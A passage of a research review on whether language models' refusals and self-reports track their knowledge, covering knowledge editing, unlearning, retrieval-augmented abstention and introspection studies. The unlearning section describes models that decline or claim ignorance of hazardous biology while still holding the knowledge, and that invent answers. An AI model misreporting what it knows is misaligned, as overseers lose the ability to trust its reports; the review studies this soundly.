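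The paper also argues that using invented events rules out familiarity as an explanation. It rules out familiarity from pretraining, but the fine-tuning went through its questions ten times, which made them familiar. The model trained on half of the pairs and reached about 50% accuracy, so the questions it could answer may have been mostly those it had trained on. A model that answered yes whenever it recognised a question would then appear to know which facts it had learned.

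A fairer test would include the control from the Kalai example, a second copy of the model trained on text that mentions the same people and events but leaves out the answers. The researchers could also use new wording when they ask the first copy about the facts it had learned, so that it couldn't rely on recognising the question.

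## Editing facts and removing them

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact, and does so more selectively than ordinary fine-tuning. Unlearning changes the weights to remove chosen knowledge. Both could help test whether refusals and self-reports track what a model knows, although researchers have mostly developed them for other purposes.

### Changing one association

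*Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai et al., 2025) gives the example of changing Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship to Syria. One of the methods tested, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix *W* in the language model as a memory that pairs keys with values. When the model reads DiCaprio's name, the activations that enter *W* act as the key, *k*. The output, *Wk*, is the value, which carries information about DiCaprio to later layers.

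ROME first uses causal tracing to locate a layer where this value strongly affects the answer. It then searches for a new value, *v*<sub>new</sub>, that makes the model name Syria. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the same key produces the new value. In simplified form, the change is

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + (*v*<sub>new</sub> − *Wk*) *k*<sup>T</sup> / (*k*<sup>T</sup>*k*)

Multiplying *W*<sub>new</sub> by *k* gives exactly *v*<sub>new</sub>, while a key at right angles to *k* still produces its old value. Real keys overlap, so the full method also adjusts the change to alter the values of other common keys as little as possible. A related method, MEMIT, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers.

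Researchers usually score an edit by whether the model gives the new answer to the original question and to paraphrases of it, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. None of these scores depends on confidence. A model that always gives its most probable answer will name Syria if Syria ranks first, whether its probability is 40% or 99%. Some benchmarks require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. These scores make sense if the goal is to correct an output, but they don't reward an editing method for making the model appropriately confident.

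### Probability and stated confidence

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that a model can express confidence through the probability of its answer or through its words. Suppose it is 80% confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. It could answer "Cowboy Carter" with a probability of 80%, or it could always answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it".

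Now suppose a developer wants to raise this confidence to 95%. Setting the probability of "Cowboy Carter" to 95% may not change what the model writes about how sure it is. But if the developer trains the model to always write the title followed by "I am 95% sure of it", the title has a probability of 100%, and the model looks certain by that measure. Adjusting only one of the two doesn't solve the problem, because it isn't clear whether a given model expresses uncertainty in probabilities or in words. Training on human preferences may shift models from probabilities towards words.

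In Gemma 3 27B, token probabilities explained little of the variation in stated confidence. If an edit gives a model a new answer, the model might therefore still report that it doesn't know.

Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few training steps on one answer would properly revise what the model believes. To test this, they trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a simplified world, in which a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. After edits, the model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the results of a Bayesian calculation. If an edit doesn't reliably change even closely related facts, there is little reason to expect it to change the model's account of what it knows.

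### Confidence in edited answers

Hasegawa and colleagues edited facts in ten open models (five base models and their chat versions) and compared the average probability of the models' answers with their accuracy. The table shows results for ROME on paraphrased questions. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model was underconfident.

| Model | Accuracy before | Gap before | Accuracy after | Gap after |
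|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0% | −12.3 | 69.0% | −14.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.5% | +3.8 | 64.2% | −8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.5% | −3.1 | 67.3% | −15.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.6% | +5.3 | 43.9% | −0.5 |

On this dataset the gap fell in all ten models, though only slightly in two. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest this is because an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is far enough ahead of the others, so the method doesn't need to raise that answer's probability further.

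That explanation fits ROME, but a similar shift appeared in nine of the ten models with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, leaves the weights unchanged and has no target probability at which to stop. The measurements before editing are also a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0% on questions as easy as DiCaprio's citizenship, which suggests that the scoring missed correct answers in an unexpected format. A model with 0% accuracy can't be underconfident, so any successful edit would probably seem to push it toward underconfidence.

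Later edits can also weaken earlier ones. *CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) used AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect unrelated knowledge, to teach Llama 3.2 3B unusual facts about household objects, such as that the user's butter knife is for tightening screws. The probability of an edited answer gradually fell as up to 200 unrelated edits were added, but not enough to undo the edit.

Both studies measure confidence as the probability a model assigns to an answer. Neither asked the models how sure they were, so the results don't cover self-reported confidence.

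### Confidence after a thousand edits

A model could become underconfident and still be more confident when right than when wrong. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested something closer to this kind of discrimination, using unedited facts.

Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from CounterFact, a standard set of edits that replace true answers with false ones. The test used 174 other facts that the model had known beforehand. Each question came with a passage that either agreed with the model's remembered answer or supported a different one. Some of the conflicting passages presented a genuine update and others a false claim. The measure was a margin:

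*M* = log *P*(alternative answer) − log *P*(remembered answer)

The margin is positive when the model favours the alternative and negative when it favours its memory. The margin's absolute value serves as the model's confidence in its choice.

Anand then ranked the choices by confidence and calculated the error rate among the most confident ones, gradually adding the rest. The share included is the coverage and the error rate is the risk. The area under the curve of risk against coverage is the average risk, so a higher value is worse.

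For example, suppose a model gets two of four choices right, so its overall accuracy is 50%. If it is most confident in the two right ones, its error rates at the four levels of coverage are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.21. If it is most confident in the two wrong ones, the error rates are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, which average 0.79.

Any change to a model's weights might do some damage, so Anand also made random changes to the same layers, matched in size to the real edits. The unedited model scored 62.75% on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

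| Change to the model | MMLU | Increase in average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same size as the LoRA edits | 62.50% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits with LoRA | 62.75% | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 60.50% | 0.102 |
| Random, much larger | 37.25% | 0.088 |

LoRA, which gave the clearest result, is a form of fine-tuning rather than a locate-and-edit method. It trains small additional matrices, here on one fact at a time. MEMIT caused nearly as large an increase, with a small loss on MMLU. The LoRA edits made the model rely more on its memory, while the MEMIT edits made it rely somewhat more on the passage. Both made its confidence a poorer guide to whether its choice was correct. After editing, the error rate among the most confident quarter of choices rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, while the overall error rate rose much less.

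The model's MMLU score held after the edits, but it became less accurate at answering from retrieved documents. When Anand gave it a set that included a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, its accuracy was 59% before editing, 47% after the LoRA edits and 45% after the MEMIT edits. Its perplexity also roughly tripled after the LoRA edits, so they did some general damage that the MMLU score didn't reflect.

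The random changes are a good control for the size of an update but not for its direction. With more aggressive LoRA settings, training on answers that Anand had shuffled among the facts narrowed the range of margins about as much as training on the intended answers did, at least after 100 edits. The training procedure evidently caused that narrowing, rather than the content of the edits. The same could be true of the gentler settings.

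The usual scores for edits didn't reflect even severe damage to the models. In three of the five model and method combinations Anand tried, MMLU accuracy fell to about chance after 1,000 edits, while the models still gave every edited answer.

### Asking whether a model knows an edited fact

None of these studies asked a model, before and after an edit, whether it knew the edited fact. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They edited Llama 3 8B Instruct, then asked it to choose between its original answer, the new answer and "Uncertain", based on its own memory. The edited models often wrote the new answer to an open question but failed to choose it from the list. With AlphaEdit, for example, the model wrote it for 78% of open questions but chose it much less often.

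The researchers conclude that such edits change only what the model writes on the surface. The edits may instead be too narrow to carry over to a different format, especially one that displays the original answer. A model's choice between two answers also differs from a report of whether it knows the answer. It might choose "Uncertain" because it finds both answers plausible.

The missing experiment needs facts that the model can't recall before the edit, so most existing sets of edits would be a poor basis for it. Hase and colleagues note that almost all tests of editing change true answers to false ones. A model that moves from one confident answer to another could reasonably report that it knows the answer both times.

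Researchers could adapt the test that used the title of Adam Kalai's thesis by editing the title into the model instead of using training text. They would first confirm, over repeated attempts, that the model couldn't give the title. In separate conversations, they would ask whether it knew the title, how sure it was, and what the title was, allowing "I don't know" as an answer. They would then edit the title into one copy of the model, without training it on self-reports, and ask the questions again in new words. They would give a second copy an edit of similar size that added Kalai's birthplace instead.

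If self-reports track knowledge, only the copy given the title should start reporting that it knows the title. The birthplace edit is an essential control because adding either fact might make the name seem familiar. ROME changes what the model retrieves when it reads a name, and Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names at the same point in Gemma 2.

### Three ways to stop giving an answer

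Unlearning allows the reverse test, because a model that tracks what it knows should start declining to answer a question once it has lost the answer. Developers use unlearning to remove private or dangerous information, and they often judge it successful if the model stops giving the answer. But a model can stop for different reasons, and its replies to two kinds of question help distinguish them.

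| What has happened | Open question | Multiple choice, with no way to decline |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer knows and admits it | Declines | Chance accuracy |
| The model no longer knows and invents | Gives a made-up answer | Chance accuracy |
| The model knows but declines | Declines | Accuracy well above chance |

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The methods belong to three families that fail in different ways.

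Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions about the unwanted topic. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the refusal rate on open questions from 6% to 15%, but accuracy on multiple choice hardly changed (71.1% before, 70.7% after), so the model still had the knowledge. However, the training replies included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism". That reply refuses on safety grounds without claiming ignorance, so a model that gives it while keeping the knowledge isn't misreporting what it knows.

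Gradient-ascent methods lower the probability of the original answers without specifying what should replace them. In the simplest version, the loss keeps growing as that probability approaches zero, so training can keep pushing the model away from the answer and damage its other abilities. A refinement called negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its MMLU score also fell from 63.8 to 50.6. The model declined to answer only 0.2% of open questions.

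The third family scrambles the model's internal representation of the topic. For example, RMU trains the activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. It was the best method at removing knowledge while preserving other abilities. But after RMU, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, declined only 1.4% of open questions, slightly fewer than before. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, it made up a description.

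### Replacing "I don't know" with irrelevant text

Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option lets a model indicate that it has lost an answer. After NPO, the 8-billion-parameter model chose this option for 71% of the questions, which looks like a success.

Gu, Du and colleagues then kept the option in the same place but replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California." If the model had been reporting ignorance, it should have stopped choosing the option, but it still chose that option 71% of the time.

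They also moved each version of the option randomly among the five positions. The table gives the percentage of questions for which models chose it. (The results for fixed and random positions may come from different models.)

| Method | Fixed: "I don't know" | Fixed: irrelevant text | Random: "I don't know" | Random: irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.1 | 2.4 | 9.9 | 3.7 |
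| Refusal training | 9.8 | 1.9 | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| NPO | 71.0 | 71.1 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| SimNPO | 57.2 | 57.2 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| GradDiff | 0.9 | 0.8 | 19.7 | 17.9 |
| RMU | not given | not given | 18.3 | 15.5 |

NPO, SimNPO and GradDiff are all gradient-ascent methods. NPO and SimNPO had mostly taught the model to choose whichever option came last. When the one option that wasn't a biology answer was moved, the rate at which the model chose it fell to about 20%, which is what random guessing would produce with five options. If the model had been rejecting the four biology answers, much as Kumaran and colleagues' models could by choosing a fifth option that meant "none of these", it should have kept choosing the remaining option after it moved.

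The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. With the option in a fixed position, the original model chose "I don't know" about 10 percentage points more often than the irrelevant text, and the model given refusal training chose it about 8 points more often. After the gradient-ascent methods, "I don't know" had no real advantage. So the models that responded to the option's meaning were the ones that still had the knowledge. But passing this test doesn't prove that a model is ignorant, because a model could learn to choose "I don't know" for questions it can answer, so researchers still need to measure its accuracy without that option.

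### Refusals after the knowledge has gone

Gu, Du and colleagues tried refusal training after RMU unlearning to make models say they didn't know the removed information. Zephyr then declined 63% of open-ended questions, but it maintained only about 40% of those refusals when asked whether it was really sure it didn't know.

The paper's own method, ReVa, worked better. It further trains a model that has already been through RMU, moving its activations on the unwanted topic towards a "refusal" direction calculated from 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons are in a particular man's brain. The model declined 61% of open questions and maintained about three quarters of those refusals. But the share it declined fell from 64% to 25% over five rounds of rephrased questions.

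One of their controls bears directly on state-tracking. When they applied ReVa to a model that still had the knowledge, it declined only 2.4% of the questions. The model that had lost the knowledge declined far more often after the same refusal training, as we would expect if refusals depended on the model's own knowledge. But without RMU, ReVa also left nearly all the model's other scores unchanged, so the training may have had little effect on that model. RMU could have made the topic's activations easier to redirect, whether or not the model detected the loss.

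### Obfuscation and removal

Refusals are better evidence of state-tracking if the model was never trained to refuse. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) developed a method that avoids such training. They distinguish removing a fact from obfuscation, which hides it among false ones. Removal should leave a model as uncertain as if the fact had never been in its training data.

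The paper's main example of obfuscation, WHP+, trains a model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the name of the person to be forgotten. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave New York City as the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian. It also answered yes to every yes-or-no question about the people it was meant to forget, whether the suggested fact was true or false.

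Sun and colleagues' own method, DF-MCQ, generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about a person and trains the model to give every option the same probability. It also trains the model to keep its original probabilities on questions about other people. The training examples contain no refusals.

| Measure, for people to forget | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions declined | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
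| Multiple-choice accuracy (chance is 20%) | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |

After DF-MCQ, the model replied that it couldn't find any information on the person. Chat models typically respond this way to unfamiliar names, so the training may have activated an existing refusal by weakening whatever normally suppresses it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, known-name features suppress this refusal. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly after DF-MCQ, declining 88% of the questions.

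Forgetting accounts for only part of the 93%. After each pass through the data, Sun and colleagues asked the model to write about the person and adjusted the learning rate so that it would refuse. This selected for refusal, even though they never showed the model an example of one.

Some of the knowledge may also have survived. The method trains the model to score at chance on multiple-choice questions, so yes-or-no questions are a more independent test. When the prompt required an answer, the model answered yes to 78% of true facts about the person but to only 58–66% of false ones. However, there were only 23 true facts, and a name can hint at someone's nationality.

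Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, trained forgetting and refusal as separate parts of one method. They tested it on models that answer questions about photographs of fictitious people. When they left out the part that suppresses answers, Qwen3-VL-8B still declined open questions convincingly, but it picked the right answer from four options 50% of the time, which shows that it still knew some of the answers it declined to give.

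When they left out the refusal part instead, the model rarely gave the right answer to an open question or said that it didn't know. It still picked the right answer 58% of the time, close to the original 62%. A model can therefore invent an answer even when it can recognise the correct one, which none of the three categories above covers. Chen and colleagues conclude that forgetting alone doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance, but this version had hardly forgotten anything.

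With both parts, the model declined appropriately, and its accuracy on forced choices fell to 16%. A score below the 25% expected from guessing can reveal the answer, because someone could rule out whatever the model picks. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found no strategy that did significantly better than chance.

However, the method trains the model to refuse questions about the same profiles it removes, so the model could be following a fixed rule to refuse questions about those people. To test this, researchers could restore one removed answer with an edit and ask the question again. A model that tracked its knowledge would answer, while one that followed the rule would still refuse.

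## Adding retrieved documents

Unlike editing or unlearning, adding a document to the prompt can change what a model can answer without changing its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can draw on them as well as its own memory. Developers use this so a model can answer questions about recent news or private records without being trained on them. It also gives researchers a simple way to supply or withhold an answer while keeping the model and the question the same.

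If a model's refusals track what it can answer, it should stop declining a question when given a document that contains the answer. An irrelevant document should make no difference, so the model should still answer what it remembers and decline the rest. If a document is misleading, a model that remembers the right answer should notice the conflict. A model that doesn't remember it may be unable to tell the false passage from a true one, so a wrong answer would not be unreasonable.

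### Predicted knowledge with a source in the prompt

An early study found that a model's estimate of whether it knows an answer rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document. Kadavath and colleagues trained this estimate, called P(IK), only on questions without documents. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, their largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%. Across many trivia questions, short articles raised P(IK) more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

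They also added hints to school math problems. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of a correct solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the model, but produced a lower P(IK) than good hints did. Hints taken from a different problem lowered P(IK), so extra text alone can't explain the increases. However, P(IK) comes from a specially trained output, so the results don't show that this information affects whether an assistant declines to answer.

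### Sufficient and insufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a rater can apply the label without knowing the correct answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is named after. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what the error means is relevant but insufficient.

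People labelled 115 question-context pairs. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 93% of the time. Joren and colleagues then used it to label larger datasets.

Joren and colleagues found that adding documents lowered abstention in the three large models they compared, from 84.1% to 52% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% in Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% in GPT-4o. They suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident, but abstention should fall anyway when the documents contain answers. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where 77.4% of the contexts were sufficient. If the 18.6% comes from the same questions, it is close to the 22.6% we'd expect from a model that declined exactly when its documents were insufficient.

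Results for insufficient contexts are more informative. Gemma 2 27B gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no documents and to 66.1% when the documents were insufficient. Questions with insufficient documents may be harder than average, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The next table shows results for the 115 contexts that people labelled.

| Model | Abstained, sufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context |
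|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models abstained much more often when the context was insufficient, so they were responding to what the documents contained. They still gave many wrong answers, although only 52 questions had insufficient contexts.

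A model doesn't always need to abstain when the context is insufficient, because it may remember the answer or need the document for only one missing step. On the larger datasets, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient contexts. The "insufficient" label describes only the document, but what the model knows also depends on its memory.

Joren and colleagues also tried to train Mistral 7B to abstain. They used 2,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several passages, and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 examples with insufficient contexts. Abstention fell from 9.2% to 2.0%, probably because the training set still contained more examples of answering without enough information than of declining. Only about 44% of the examples had sufficient contexts, so roughly 700 of the insufficient ones kept their original answers.

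### Irrelevant documents

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested the four combinations of whether the model knew the answer from memory and whether the documents supplied it. They used Llama for English questions and Qwen for Chinese ones, mainly in versions with about 7 billion parameters.

The measure of confidence was how often sixteen sampled answers to the same question agreed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between this confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. On one set of English questions, Llama scored 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 when one of the ten was helpful. Adding ten more irrelevant passages to the helpful one hardly changed the score (0.028), so the model was evidently good at finding the useful passage. But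 a model that is nearly always right and nearly always confident also gets a very low Brier score, so the improvement doesn't show that Llama got better at recognising its own mistakes.

Irrelevant passages also made the models refuse more questions, including ones they reliably answered without documents. The rates in the table, derived from the published results, show how often Qwen2.5-7B refused questions it could and couldn't answer from memory. One version was trained with R-Tuning, in this case with "I don't know" as the target for questions the model got wrong. Another was trained on prompts containing only irrelevant passages, with the correct answer as the target for questions the model could answer from memory and a refusal for the rest.

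| Version | No documents: known / unknown | Ten irrelevant: known / unknown | One helpful, nine irrelevant: known / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% / 5% | 36% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 11% / 28% | 68% / 76% | 7% / 7% |
| Trained with irrelevant passages | 4% / 17% | 27% / 58% | 17% / 29% |

With ten irrelevant passages, the original model was about as likely to refuse a question it knew as one it didn't. The passages also made its answers less accurate. It got half of the known questions wrong, so some of the extra refusals may reflect a real loss of ability. R-Tuning made the model refuse far more often but did little to improve its ability to tell known questions from unknown ones.

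Training with irrelevant passages worked better, but it made the model refuse too often when a passage was helpful. The trained model refused 29% of the questions it didn't know from memory, even though the answer was in the prompt. The original model refused none of them and got 86% right. The training seems to have taught the model to refuse when it didn't remember the answer, and a document that supplied the answer only partly prevented this.

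### Misleading documents

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested the same questions with four kinds of context, each with five passages. In the supportive context, all five contained the answer. The degraded context replaced two of these with related passages that lacked the answer. In the missing context, no passage contained the answer. The misleading context had one false passage and four that lacked the answer. For a question about who sang a particular song, for example, Setiawan created the false passage by replacing Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's throughout a passage about the singer.

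The three models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When prompted to abstain if the context lacked enough information, they answered 79.3% of questions with supportive contexts and 79.0% with degraded ones. The next table shows how often they answered in the other two conditions, where they should have abstained. Natural Questions consists mostly of simple factual questions.

| Model | Natural Questions, missing | Natural Questions, misleading | HotpotQA, missing | HotpotQA, misleading |
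|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0% | 43.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 19.4% |

On average, the models answered 41.6% of the misleading questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking them to reason about the context first lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. Setiawan suggests that the models did better on HotpotQA because a changed name often breaks the links between facts, which makes the passage look inconsistent.

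These errors don't show that the models ignored what they knew. The models were instructed to use only the context, and without documents they answered only 12% of these questions correctly. For most of the questions, then, they had no correct memory that contradicted the false passage, and trusting it was reasonable. Joren and colleagues' definition also counts a passage as sufficient when the answer it supports is wrong.

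Trust in the false passage doesn't explain every answer, though. About a third of the answers were neither correct nor the planted error, although some of these may have been shortened versions of the planted name. Only 3% of all answers were correct, so the false passage may have prevented the recall of some correct answers.

Setiawan also had the models answer without documents and abstain if this answer conflicted with the one they gave with documents. This lowered the answer rate to 13.3% in the misleading condition, but also to 33.4% in the supportive condition. When a model's memory is this poor, a conflict between its memory and a document is weak evidence that the document is wrong.

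### What makes a document persuasive

Setiawan's models responded to the content of the passages and not just their presence, since they did not answer in the missing condition, which also contained five passages. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity to content in larger models in *LIT-RAGBench*. They wrote questions about fictional companies, products and people, so only the documents could supply the answers. Of the 60 questions that called for abstention, they made 54 by removing the supporting documents from an answerable question. The other six had contradictory or incomplete documents. The table shows results for the English versions.

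| Model | Abstained correctly | Abstained when the documents held the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 9.3% |

This is good evidence of state-tracking because the questions stayed nearly the same while the available answers changed. However, the test is small, and the prompt told the models to say so when they lacked evidence.

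Models are worse at declining to answer when a retrieved document is related to the question but doesn't answer it. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models declined legal questions 95% of the time when the passages were random, and 74–77% when the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer.

*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) isolated one cause by giving models pages that named only the broader family of the correct disease, such as hyperlipidemia when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia. The models had to say which disease a drug treats or should not be used for, choosing from five diseases and "Not enough information to tell." Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a page that mentioned neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points compared with no page, while a page that named only the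 family raised it by 14.7 points. When the models answered from pages that named only the family, they were right 45–59% of the time.

The two groups of pages covered different facts, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited pages that named the exact disease. The models abstained 17.4 points less when the disease's name was replaced with the name of its family than when the sentence containing it was deleted. The question was the same in both versions, and neither stated the answer. The models seem to respond partly to whether a passage looks as if it contains an answer. Like familiarity with a name, that appearance is usually a useful sign, but it can mislead.

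This also helps explain why retrieval sometimes raises abstention. *DeclineCraft* asked 27 models about features added to the game Minecraft after the retrieved documents were written. A single retrieval of five passages raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Without documents, Llama 3.3 70B invented a protection value for copper horse armour. It abstained when given retrieved passages, which listed only the older kinds of armour. A list that omits the item may make the gap easier to notice.

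### Models that decide when to search

Many newer systems choose whether to search again, and this can undo the benefit. When *DeclineCraft* let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). One possible reason is that further searches return more text that resembles an answer.

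*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned unknown facts, rested on false premises or left out necessary details. Search could not supply a definite answer to these questions as asked, so it shouldn't have reduced abstention. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%.

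Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2's abstention rose slightly. The pattern holds for most of these systems but is much weaker than the overall average suggests.

The content of the retrieved documents mattered more. In tests by Xie and colleagues, six models abstained on 16–20% of unanswerable questions when the search returned only documents that seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when it returned only documents indicating that the question had none. The questions differed between the two groups, so the documents may not account for the whole gap. Adding ten documents per question that pointed out the problem with the question raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search system rarely ranked them highly enough.

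Including examples of appropriate abstention in the prompt had a larger effect, raising correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4% in the same six models. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. The models could therefore recognise more unanswerable questions than they usually declined.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also change how often a model abstains, even when the evidence stays the same. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a previous assistant message that confidently stated an answer lowered Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points when the retrieved evidence was neutral. A user who insisted on an answer raised abstention by 41.3 points in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. But that user also asked the model to confirm a claim, and the researchers counted replies that it couldn't confirm the claim as abstentions, so the user's insistence may not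 have caused the increase.

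## Self-reports after a model's behaviour has been changed

Models also make statements about how they behave, such as that they avoid risks or wouldn't abandon a correct answer under pressure. As with "I don't know", researchers can test whether these statements track the model's behaviour by changing the model. They fine-tune it on examples of a new behaviour, without training it to describe that behaviour, and then ask it again how it behaves.

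### Predicting a property of an answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of their reply to a prompt, such as its second character. If a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The researchers asked for a property because a model could give the reply itself just by answering the prompt. The models had to predict without writing out their reasoning.

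Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
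|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

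Finally, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training contained no questions about how the model would reply to a prompt, but it changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had moved towards the new behaviour, although about 43% matched neither (assuming none matched both). Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

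Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would reply and then identifying the property it was asked to predict. If so, new training that changed its replies would automatically change its predictions to match, because the same weights produce both. The model wouldn't need a stored description of itself.

The failures fit this explanation. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the length of their reply or the sentiment of a film review they would write, and they could hardly work out either in one step. They also had no special insight into whether they would change an answer when challenged. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

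Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an average self-advantage in newer models that had no special training (*p* = 0.021). In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly assigned labels. The model got better at predicting the first word of its replies, although the training included no prediction tasks. However, the prediction question contained the original question, which may simply have triggered the label learned for it.

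### Explanations that follow a changing model

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations stay accurate while training changes the model. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. In one task, that part was a hint suggesting an answer to an exam question. In another, it was a description of the user's role, which could affect whether the model refused a request.

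The training labels described the original model's behaviour and stayed fixed. To limit how far the behaviour drifted, the researchers minimised

explanation error + *λ* × (change in behaviour)

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty on drift. The behaviour still changed somewhat, so some labels became out of date. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time in the hint task and 63% in the refusal task. Without the penalty, they matched the original behaviour better than the current one.

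Guo and colleagues also deliberately changed the model's behaviour. In one experiment, they added harmful requests paired with direct refusals to the training data, without explanations of the resulting behaviour. The model's explanations again fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. In another, they taught the model answers to nonsense questions. It correctly explained 90.5% of those answers, while a model without this training did no better than chance.

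Swapping activations between prompts moved the answer and the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests both depend on much of the same computation. The result is also consistent with self-simulation, because the request for an explanation includes the original prompt.

### Describing a general tendency

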